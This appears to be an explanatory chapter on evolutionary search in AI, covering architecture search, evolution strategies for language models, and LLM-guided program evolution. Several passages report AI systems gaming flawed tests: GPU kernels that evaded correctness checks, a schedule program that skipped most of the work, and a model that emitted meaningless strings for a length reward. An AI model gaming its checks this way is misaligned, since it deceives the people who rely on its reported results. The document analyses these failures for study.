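Every loophole adds work to a search, because somebody has to notice it, find the cause, change the test and run the search again. Lehman and colleagues describe the fixes but rarely say how long they took, so the total time is unknown. Most of the fixes were small changes to a program. Finding the problem was often harder, since a high score doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulated solutions do. Program repair has the same difficulty. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) points out that developers must check patches by hand because passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct.

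Researchers sometimes abandon a project when the search keeps exploiting flaws in its test. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring them with the physicists' well-tested model. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced low energies by breaking a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

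People usually write tests to catch the mistakes that other people make, but a test for an evolutionary search must also exclude solutions that no competent person would propose. A programmer who writes a sorting routine by hand knows without a test that the numbers must still be there afterwards. A geologist knows what rock layers look like, but a search for underground structures that matched echo measurements produced chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks because nobody had put that knowledge into the score. Developers of language models have since had to deal with similar behaviour.

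Weimer recommends a quick check of whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass the tests. He also argues that the quality of a repair is limited by the repair method or the test suite, whichever is worse. If the test suite is worse, a better search method won't help. He asks whether programmers should spend their time writing good specifications instead of debugging.

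## Neural networks: evolved and designed structures, evolved and trained weights

Designing a neural network involves two separate problems, choosing its structure and setting its *weights*. The structure is how many layers the network has, how they connect and what each layer does to the numbers it receives. The weights are adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next. People can use search to find either. In the food-and-poison networks, both the connections and the weights evolved.

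### The case against building in human knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He observed that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and a method based on large amounts of search or learning outperforms theirs. In his view, this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, so researchers plan as if the supply were fixed.

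His examples come from four fields. In 1997 a chess program that relied on deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced methods that looked for edges and cylinders.

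Sutton's "search" is broader than evolutionary search. A chess program searches by looking ahead through possible moves, and the learning in his recent examples mostly uses gradient descent. Sutton therefore gives no reason in his essay to prefer evolution to gradient descent. He wants people to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity."

It is also hard to say how much human knowledge the winning methods left out. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. People chose that structure because they knew that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply written a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks acknowledged that Sutton had many good examples. He added that the lesson suited a common preference among newcomers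 to AI for adding computing power to a learning network over designing a specialised structure.

Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the food-and-poison experiment, proposed in 2019 to automate the structure too. On what he called the manual path to AI, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combine them into a working whole, a step he expected to be enormously difficult. An *AI-generating algorithm* would instead find the network structures and learning methods, and generate the environments in which the system learns. Clune cited evolution on Earth as a precedent, since it did all three, though it took enormous resources.

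Hannun also argues that researchers tend to follow trends and refine existing models, so they may miss much better structures that look nothing like the current ones. He expected evolutionary algorithms to replace hand-designed structures with evolved ones, as deep learning had replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with learned ones.

### Searches for better structures

*Neural architecture search* is an automated search for a network's structure. Some versions use the evolutionary loop for the structure only and train the weights by gradient descent. Each candidate is a description of a network. To score it, the program builds the network, trains it and measures its accuracy on examples not used in training.

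This makes each evaluation slow. If training one candidate takes two hours, 10,000 candidates take more than two years on a single processor. Researchers usually save time by training smaller networks briefly and assuming that the best small ones will also be the best when enlarged.

In 2019, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used regularised evolution, which discards the oldest candidate in the population instead of the worst. A network that scored well by luck can't stay for long, and its structure survives only if its descendants also score well after training from scratch. The best evolved network was competitive with the leading human-designed image classifiers, but people had designed much of the evolved network too. The search filled in two small modules from a short list of operations already known to work, and a fixed plan determined how to stack the modules.

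David So and colleagues, also at Google, evolved a better version of the transformer, the structure behind nearly all large language models. They put the human-designed transformer into the starting population, so the search only had to improve on it. Their Evolved Transformer translated somewhat better than the original at the same size, most clearly in small models.

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, gave the search much less help. Starting from empty programs, it evolved whole learning algorithms from elementary mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. However, it worked on small image problems, and the researchers still supplied a framework with separate parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

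Evolution and other clever search methods may have contributed less to this success than it seems. In a 2019 control experiment, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search was competitive with leading architecture-search methods on two standard benchmarks. If structures picked at random from a set do nearly as well as carefully selected ones, most of the success is due to the people who defined the set.

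The carbon emissions from these searches also became controversial. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that the Evolved Transformer search had emitted as much carbon as several cars do over their lifetimes. David Patterson and colleagues, whose group included Google researchers who knew how the search had run, reported in 2021 that this estimate was many times too high. It assumed that the search had trained full-sized models, when it had mostly trained small ones. It also assumed less efficient chips and data centres than Google had used. The correction makes architecture search look far less wasteful, but it doesn't show whether the search found something that people would have missed.

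According to Hannun, evolutionary searches for structures had produced mixed results by 2021, and people working by hand usually did better. Openly available language models from 2025 and 2026, such as Qwen and Llama, still use variations on the transformer, which people designed in 2017. Developers of the leading closed models publish too little to show whether automated search chose some details, but nothing they have published suggests that evolution found the overall structure.

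### How evolution strategies set weights

People have also used evolution to set the weights of a structure they designed, mostly with a family of methods called *evolution strategies*. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, recount. The versions now used on large networks don't keep any offspring:

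1. Make *N* copies of the network and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Score every copy.
3. Multiply each copy's random changes by its score, average the results, and move the original network in that direction.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the estimate as

estimated gradient = 1/(*Nσ*) × sum of (score of copy *i* × *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>)

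where *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of random numbers for copy *i*, drawn from a bell curve, and *σ* is the size of the changes. The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest.

Suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both currently zero, and its score is 3*a* + *b*. The correct gradient is (3, 1), because raising *a* helps three times as much as raising *b*. The search has no access to this formula, so it tries two copies of the network with *σ* = 0.1.

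| Changes to *a* and *b* | Score | Estimate from this copy alone |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.4 | (4, 4) |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | (2, −2) |
| Average of both copies | | (3, 1) |

Judging from the first copy alone, *b* appears to matter as much as *a*, and judging from the second alone, raising *b* appears to do harm. These errors cancel exactly in the average because the changes in this example form a convenient pattern. With random changes, the errors would cancel only approximately.

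Unlike gradient descent, evolution strategies can use a score that changes in jumps, such as the number of tests passed. They improve the average score of networks near the current one, and this average changes smoothly even when the score jumps.

### Why the number of samples can grow with the number of weights

Larger networks make the errors worse. Suppose that only one weight in a network affects the score. A copy scores well if its random change to that weight happens to be good, but the method also gives credit to the random changes in all the other weights. Averaging over more copies reduces these errors, while adding weights creates more of them. For a network with *d* weights, Dailey and colleagues derive

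length of the error / length of the useful step = √((*d* − 1)/*N*)

when the score changes in proportion to the weights.

| Weights | Copies scored | Error compared with useful step |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | equal |
| 10,001 | 100 | 10 times longer |
| 10,001 | 10,000 | equal |
| 7 billion | 30 | about 15,000 times longer |

The number of copies has to grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the error no larger than the useful step. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 7 billion evaluations for each step.

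Gradient descent avoids this with *backpropagation*, which calculates the effect of every weight in one pass backwards through the network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 3 and then by a weight of 5. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 30. Raising the second weight by a small amount raises the output by 6 times that amount, because that weight multiplies 6. Raising the first weight by the same amount raises the output by 2 × 5 = 10 times that amount, because the first weight multiplies 2 and the second weight then multiplies the result by 5.

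In a deeper network, backpropagation calculates the effect of the last layer once and reuses it for every layer before it. This takes only a few times as much arithmetic as running the network once, however many weights there are. Getting the same information by changing one weight at a time would require running the network again for each weight.

Backpropagation also has drawbacks. The computer has to store the gradients and the intermediate results from the forward pass, and when a large model is trained on many machines, they have to send each other those gradients. With evolution strategies, each machine only needs to send a score, because the others can recreate its random changes from a short number called a seed. Sarkar and colleagues also point out that evolution strategies work on networks with discrete parts, for which no gradient exists. The choice of training method therefore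 limits which structures people can consider.

### From game-playing networks to language models

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that evolution strategies could train networks for video games and simulated robots about as well as reinforcement learning. The amount of practice needed varied a lot between tasks. To match the score of a standard reinforcement learning method, evolution strategies needed 1.4 million simulated steps for a swimmer, compared with the standard method's 4.6 million, and 38 million for a two-legged walker, compared with 4.8 million. The method suited large clusters of computers because the machines needed to exchange very little data.

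These networks had at most a few million weights. A 2019 theoretical analysis found that the difficulty of exploring by changing weights grew with the square of their number. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) says many researchers assumed the method could not work on language models with billions of weights.

Qiu and colleagues tried it anyway, with 30 copies of the model per step. They started with seven existing language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights and trained them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The only feedback was a score for the finished answer.

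For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with two reinforcement learning methods. One was GRPO, which generates several answers to each question, compares their scores and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. All methods could use the same number of scored answers. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, against 21 for GRPO, and did better on all seven models. The researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout.

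An independent test did not reproduce the advantage. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gap was 22 points, and the others were about 4 points or less. The next table shows results for the two models that both teams trained on Countdown, using the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO results.

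| Model | Evolution strategies: Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies: Abdi and colleagues | GRPO: Qiu and colleagues | GRPO: Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 53.0% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 15.2% | 14.5% | 37.6% |

The two studies' results differ mostly on GRPO, which scored two to four times as high in the second study. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or scoring may explain this. Qiu and colleagues' large lead is therefore probably due as much to GRPO's low scores in their study as to the strength of their method. But even in the second study, evolution strategies came within a few points of GRPO on most tasks, which would have been surprising a few years earlier.

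Accuracy on a single attempt may not be the best basis for comparing evolution strategies with GRPO. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation and tested the trained models with several attempts at each problem. GRPO improved the first attempt more, but evolution strategies gave a higher chance that at least one of 16 or 32 attempts was right. In one group of experiments, models trained with GRPO did worse than before training on both the 16-attempt and 32-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Models trained with GRPO tend to concentrate on a few ways of answering, so their later attempts often repeat the mistakes of the first.

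Part of their explanation is that varied models make different mistakes. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, and each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91%. For two attempts by a model that is right half the time, the chance is 75%, although the average success rate is the same. However, training produces only one final model, and Ba and colleagues can prove that it keeps this advantage only under certain conditions.

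### Side effects: loopholes and forgotten skills

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether evolution strategies would exploit a flawed score. They rewarded a language model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether they were right. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. With evolution strategies, it did not do this in any of the reported runs, even without the penalty.

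The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies reward a group of similar networks rather than a single network. A loophole that works for only one exact set of weights gains little, because most of the similar networks fail to exploit it. This is plausible, but it would only protect against fragile loopholes. Sims's virtual creatures, for example, found a sturdier one when they gained speed by falling over, since slightly taller or shorter creatures could fall over too. The evidence is also limited to one simple task, with four runs for each setting.

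Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies can also make a model forget abilities it already had. They trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks a sensible continuation of an everyday description. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score stopped improving much after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and Abdi and colleagues suspected that this caused the forgetting.

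Ba and colleagues disagree about the cause. They found that a small share of larger weight changes accounted for the improvement on the trained task, while most of the others had little effect. With suitable training settings, their models largely kept their other skills. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set; Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples for each task. If they are right, more varied training data should prevent most of the forgetting. But the two studies used different settings, so neither rules out the other's explanation.

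### Why thirty copies can be enough

By the formula above, 30 copies should be far too few for a model with 7 billion weights. For each unit of movement in the useful direction, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the total movement over a training run matched the prediction for a random walk to within a few percent, as Dailey and colleagues report, which means nearly all of the movement is noise.

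The explanation is that most of this noise does no harm. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the loss in score from random movement is

loss = *α*<sup>2</sup>/(2*N*) × total curvature

where *α* is the step size and the total curvature adds up how sharply the score bends downwards in every direction. Directions in which the score is flat add nothing. The number of copies therefore has to grow with the total curvature, which can be small even when there are billions of weights. If only 30 directions mattered, for example, 30 copies would keep the harmful part of the error about as long as the useful step.

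Earlier research had suggested that few directions in weight space matter once a language model has received its general training. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a model within a small random part of its weight space could work as well as adjusting all its weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme result, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer copies.

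When Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 randomly changed copies scored worse than the original for much of the run, yet the original kept improving. With so many weights, all the random changes have nearly the same total size, so they damage the model by similar amounts. Suppose the original scores 80% and two copies score 61% and 59%. The difference between the copies still indicates which changes were less harmful, and a much smaller step in the direction of those changes can improve the original.

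Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training went worse. Very small changes barely affect the score, so it is hard to tell a good direction from chance. Moving only towards the best of the 30 copies also worked, but not as well as averaging all of them.

This differs greatly from the evolutionary loop that produced Thompson's circuit, which was one of the candidates he tested. Here every candidate can be worse than its parent, and the program uses them only to estimate which way to move, then discards them all. Dailey and colleagues regard the process as a new kind of optimisation, different from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods. But the useful part of each step points along the gradient, so success here is only limited evidence for the power of selection.

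### Training from random weights

All of these language-model experiments began with a model that gradient descent had already trained on a large amount of text. Sarkar and colleagues also tried evolution strategies on a language model with random weights, and training it this way needed far more copies.

The EGGROLL method reduces the computation needed to train neural networks with large populations. Changing a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights normally takes nearly 17 million random numbers for each copy of the network. EGGROLL draws only 8,192, as one column and one row of 4,096 numbers, and multiplies them to fill the whole grid. With large populations, this made training billion-weight models about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the shortcut adds less than 0.1% to the sampling error for a layer of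 this width.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained a small network to predict text one character at a time. People had designed its structure to run entirely on 8-bit whole numbers, which would have made ordinary backpropagation awkward. When each training step used 1,048,576 copies of the network, its prediction error was 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on equally large batches of text. The evolved network's error was 5% lower, but it used about 180 times as much processor time. The two networks had different structures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. With only two copies per step, the evolved network did much worse.

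The same method was much more competitive on models that already had their general training. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware and with the same running time. Without backpropagation, each processor had enough memory to generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64. A 14-billion-weight model improved from 7% to 33% on one mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on another. That training run took 12 hours on 32 processors, which did not have enough memory for GRPO.

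Evolution can therefore adjust an existing language model with billions of weights, at least up to 14 billion, contrary to the claim that it can't scale that far. The claim may still hold for creating a language model. A search that starts from random weights has no earlier training to make most directions harmless, and in the one direct test it needed about a million copies per step to train a network far smaller than any useful language model.

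## Evolutionary search with a language model writing the variants

Most random changes to a working program break it, so evolving software by blind mutation wastes nearly all of its evaluations. Researchers now often have a language model write the changes instead. Because the model has learned from a huge amount of existing code, it can propose edits that a programmer might try. The model's weights stay fixed while the programs evolve, whereas training the model on test scores would change them.

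Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first well-known system of this kind. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). One problem they gave it was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, so that no three lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 points, the largest set mathematicians had found contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

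### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

For the grid problem, FunSearch works like this:

1. People write the fixed parts of the program. One routine goes through the points in order of priority and adds each point that doesn't complete a line. A second function sets the priorities, and only that function evolves. Its first version gives every point the same priority.
2. An *archive* stores the programs found so far with their scores. FunSearch divides it into "islands" that evolve separately, so one early success can't take over the whole search. From time to time it clears the worst islands and restarts them with good programs from the others.
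3. The system picks two programs from one island, favouring high scores, and puts them into a prompt in order of quality.
4. The language model writes what it predicts would be the next, better version.
5. An automatic evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the resulting set. It rejects programs that crash, take too long or break the rules.
6. The surviving program goes into the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 3.

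Only step 4 differs much from the loop that evolved a walking robot. A language model can add a function and the code that calls it in a single edit, whereas under natural selection each part has to be useful by itself.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, extends the method from short functions to whole files of several hundred lines. Its prompts can include a description of the problem and the results of earlier programs. It uses stronger models than FunSearch and typically needs thousands of samples rather than millions. Most independent comparisons use OpenEvolve, an open-source program built on the same ideas.

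### Where knowledge of existing designs enters

The starting program is the most direct way for people to supply what they already know. To improve matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a standard gradient-descent program for finding multiplication methods and evolved changes to it. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. They started from about 300 lines of Python that already contained instructions for varying known codes and a pattern found in good ones. Their prompts also explained the relevant algebra.

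How much the model's training contributed is harder to determine. In the same study, the search converged on a family of codes that mathematicians already knew, although no prompt mentioned it. The model may have reproduced the family from its training or derived it from the scores, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, propose evolving a population of written design principles, which the model turns into code only to test them. They report that this method finds good programs more efficiently and transfers better to new problems, and that combining it with ordinary code evolution works better still.

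### AlphaEvolve's results

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. His method, applied at two levels, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because a program can divide them into blocks and apply the method again to each block. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can be divided this way five times, and (48/49)<sup>5</sup> is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications. The extra additions may cancel that gain on a real computer.

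The table compares some of AlphaEvolve's results with the best earlier ones, which came partly from people and partly from other computer searches.

| Problem | Best earlier result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix | 66 | 63 |
| Equal spheres that can touch one central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
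| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a unit square | 2.634 | 2.635 |

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the improvements are small, and nobody knows how much effort mathematicians had put into each earlier record. But the results are easy to trust because anyone can check them. For example, a list of 593 spheres can be checked by calculating the distances between them.

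Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres. Another search sped up part of the software for training Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Google reported these figures itself, but it measured the scheduling gain in working data centres as well as in the simulator that scored the candidates.

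### A genetic algorithm with a higher score and weaker codes

Records don't show whether the language model was necessary. The quantum-code study tested this by running ordinary genetic algorithms, which make random changes, on the same problem.

A quantum error-correcting code spreads *k* protected qubits, the units of quantum information, over *n* physical ones. Its *distance d* is the smallest number of qubits in which errors can corrupt the protected information without being detectable. A good code has large *k* and *d* for its size, so researchers compare codes by

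figure of merit = *k* × *d*<sup>2</sup> / *n*

A well-known code with 144 physical qubits, 12 protected ones and a distance of 12 has a figure of merit of 12.

The language model rewrote Python programs that generate codes of many sizes. In five campaigns, Cruz-Benito and colleagues screened about 200,000 codes and found 465 distinct ones. This took 140 hours and cost about $400 in model fees. None of the new codes beat the best earlier figure of merit for its size, excluding unproven upper bounds and a code that turned out to be two copies of the well-known one.

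For the comparison with genetic algorithms, the researchers added up the largest *k* each method found at each of eight sizes. They left out distance because their estimates of it had been unreliable.

| Method | Codes evaluated | Sum of largest *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, unchanged | 21,962 | 276 |
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm changing the formula of each code | 80,000 | 703 |
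| Genetic algorithm changing the same kind of Python program | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language model, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

The second genetic algorithm beat the language model by 47% with a fraction of the evaluations, but all its codes had a distance of at most 2. The largest possible *k* is half of *n*, which adds up to 1,080 over the eight sizes, and the algorithm reached 96% of that. A code with *k* = *n*/2 and a distance of 2 has a figure of merit of only 2, whatever its size. After verification, the language model's codes had figures of merit of up to 8, or 12 if the double copy counts. The first genetic algorithm's better codes reached no more than 4.

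Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison. The two methods had very different budgets, the second genetic algorithm received no feedback on distance, and the language model's feedback on distance was often wrong. A genetic algorithm rewarded for the full figure of merit might have done much better. The experiment does show that random changes are enough to maximise a simple score, so a high score alone is not evidence that the language model contributed anything.

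The model's most inventive edit also raised the score more than it advanced the goal. The code with the largest *k* kept two variables separate, and the model wrote a new strategy based on that separation. The score rose by 40%, the largest gain in that line of programs. Exact calculation later showed that every code of this type had a distance of 2 or 4.

### Why one run can pick the wrong winner

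Luck makes it hard to compare search methods. FunSearch reached 512 points in only 4 of 140 runs, so a researcher who tried it once would probably have concluded that it couldn't beat the record.

In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues point out that most studies run each method only one to three times. They ran three methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and the same small language model throughout. One task was to plan cheap data transfers between cloud data centres. The table gives the scores in thousandths, where higher is better.

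| Method | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a single run but the best for 40 runs. This happens when a method's results vary a lot. Suppose method A always scores 10, while method B scores 5 in 90% of runs and 20 in the rest. A has the higher average, 10 versus 6.5, but in 40 runs B has a 98.5% chance of scoring 20 at least once.

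The best way to split a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs also varied. On a scheduling task for language-model servers, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. On another task, AdaEvolve stopped benefiting from further iterations after 40.

Oved and colleagues ran each method exactly 40 times, so each entry in the 40-run column is the best result from a single set of runs, and another 40 runs might produce a different order. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against ranking methods by one run than for any particular winner.

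### Hypotheses compared with repeated sampling

Evolutionary search makes little use of a model's ability to reason about why a change might work. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent to do this reasoning more deliberately. Before each change, a language model had to write a hypothesis and predict the new score. Afterwards, it had to explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a different way to think about the problem.

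The task was to find the short DNA pattern that a given protein binds to, using sequences where it had bound. The agent wrote a new program called DALE, which was scored on how well it ranked real binding sequences above shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DALE averaged 0.842 over 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a widely used program written by specialists. DALE was also 11 times faster than STREME after it was converted from Python to C, a faster language.

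Smith then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. He ran each of ten versions ten times, with about 15 attempts per run. For comparison, he collected single attempts by the same model, with no feedback or memory, and calculated the expected best score among 15 of them.

| Method | Average best score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.803 | 111 million |
| Best of 15 separate attempts | 0.846 | about 15 million |
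| Loop without the scientific steps | 0.861 | |
| Minimal loop | 0.891 | about 5 million |

The minimal loop showed the model only the task, the scoring method, a starting program and its last attempt. It was the only version that clearly beat both sets of single attempts Smith had collected. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the set that used the simpler prompt. The full method did worse than repeated sampling and used over seven times as many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Scores fell inside the range the agents predicted only 32% to 61% of the time, and the agents did not get better at predicting as a run went on.

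Smith originally argued that an agent with hypotheses would need far fewer attempts than evolutionary search. His experiment changed his mind, and he now thinks such agents mostly sample and recombine what the model learned in training. When he tested the programs on real DNA from 53 proteins, the best program from his agents scored 0.877 and the best single attempt scored 0.876. Three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, scored between 0.85 and 0.86. One variant of another evolutionary run scored 0.882, but repeats did not match it.

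That comparison is uneven, because the evolutionary systems made over a thousand evaluations and the agents usually made a few dozen at most. But OpenEvolve had already reached 0.850 by its tenth evaluation, so most of the extra evaluations added little. The study also covers only one model and one task. People have written programs to find DNA patterns for over thirty years, so the model's training data probably included many good ideas for this task. Deliberate hypotheses may help more on problems that the training data covers less well.

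### Searched GPU programs compared with experts' programs

A more demanding comparison uses *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). Experts spend months tuning the most important ones, and a computer can time a new version in seconds or minutes.

*K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary evolutionary loops are badly suited to this work. A large speed-up may need several changes in sequence, and a loop that keeps only faster programs will discard the first change if it brings no benefit by itself. The loop may also drop a good idea because the first program that uses it has a bug.

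K-Search therefore stores ideas separately from code. A language model maintains a tree of possible optimisations and rates how promising each is. The system keeps trying to implement the highest-rated idea until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement. The model then updates its ratings, adds new ideas and removes hopeless ones.

Each method had 120 evaluations per run on four kernels. A score of 100 meant matching the speed of expert-written code from the FlashInfer library. K-Search averaged 56, OpenEvolve 27, and ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system, 25. Planning thus roughly doubled the score, but the experts' code was still nearly twice as fast as K-Search's.

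K-Search did better on a kernel from a public competition. After 300 evaluations, its program took 1,030 microseconds, while the fastest entry on the leaderboard took 1,074. The competition had already closed, so Cao and colleagues timed their program on their own machines. The 4% lead is small enough that a difference between machines could explain it.

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with a fully automatic agent in *Ask, Don't Equip*. They gave the agent analysis tools, documentation and a memory for lessons, and had it write a replacement for FlashAttention-3, an expert-written kernel used heavily in language models. The agent's kernel reached about half the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 35 steps, and the next 98 steps produced no real improvement. The final version selected as best was identical to an earlier candidate and was chosen because one of its 54 timings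 happened to be fast.

The researchers then tried an agent that a person guided with short messages, many of them questions, without writing any code. The agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same 26 test configurations. At one point, the person asked which configurations were lowering the average. The agent could have checked this at any time, but it did so only after the question, and found that several configurations still used a slow backup routine. Fixing that raised the average from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours.

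The comparison used one run of each agent, and the guided one had already spent two days on a related kernel. The person guiding it also had expertise in computer systems, so the questions partly reflected an engineer's understanding of where to look. In a later test, evolutionary search raised another kernel from 0.29 to 0.78 times the expert speed and then stalled. The search had been changing only the kernel, but the remaining delay was in the code that launched it.

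### Speed-ups that came from flawed tests

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. Sakana claimed that the system made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Soon after, someone outside the company tested a kernel for which Sakana had reported a huge speedup and measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that some kernels had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory to avoid the check for correct answers. It apologised and withdrew the affected claims.

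Sakana's researchers later published a stricter benchmark with more varied test conditions. Correctness checks are essential because wrong programs are common. Oliaro and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 55% of the GPU programs that language models evolved gave wrong results. If a test misses a few of these, selection will favour them, because skipping part of the work is an easy way to make a program faster.

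Oved and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in a widely used test for database schedules. The test checked that a schedule was valid but not that it was complete. AdaEvolve's best program left out nearly all of the work and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Only 2 of the 40 runs found this extreme version. A random sample of three runs would have had a 15% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 would have had a 76% chance. Using more runs therefore finds more faults in the test, as well as giving a better comparison of methods.

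In the quantum-code study, the test gave scores that were too high even though no program exploited a bug. The usual way to estimate a code's distance is to search at random for small undetectable errors. If the search misses them, the code appears better than it is, so mistakes always raise the score. For one code, 150,000 trials gave a distance of up to 24, while exact calculation gave 2.

Calculating a code's exact distance took about ten minutes, so doing it for all 200,000 would have taken nearly four years of computing. The researchers rejected bad programs with a two-second check, estimated distances for the rest, and calculated exact distances or firmer upper bounds for about 400 survivors. In the last two campaigns, they also used the slower calculation during the search, so selection no longer depended on the estimate alone.

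### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Jeff Clune and researchers from Sakana, used evolution to improve *coding agents*, which are programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run tests. In their Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent from an archive produces a new agent by editing its own program, but not the language model inside it. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works.

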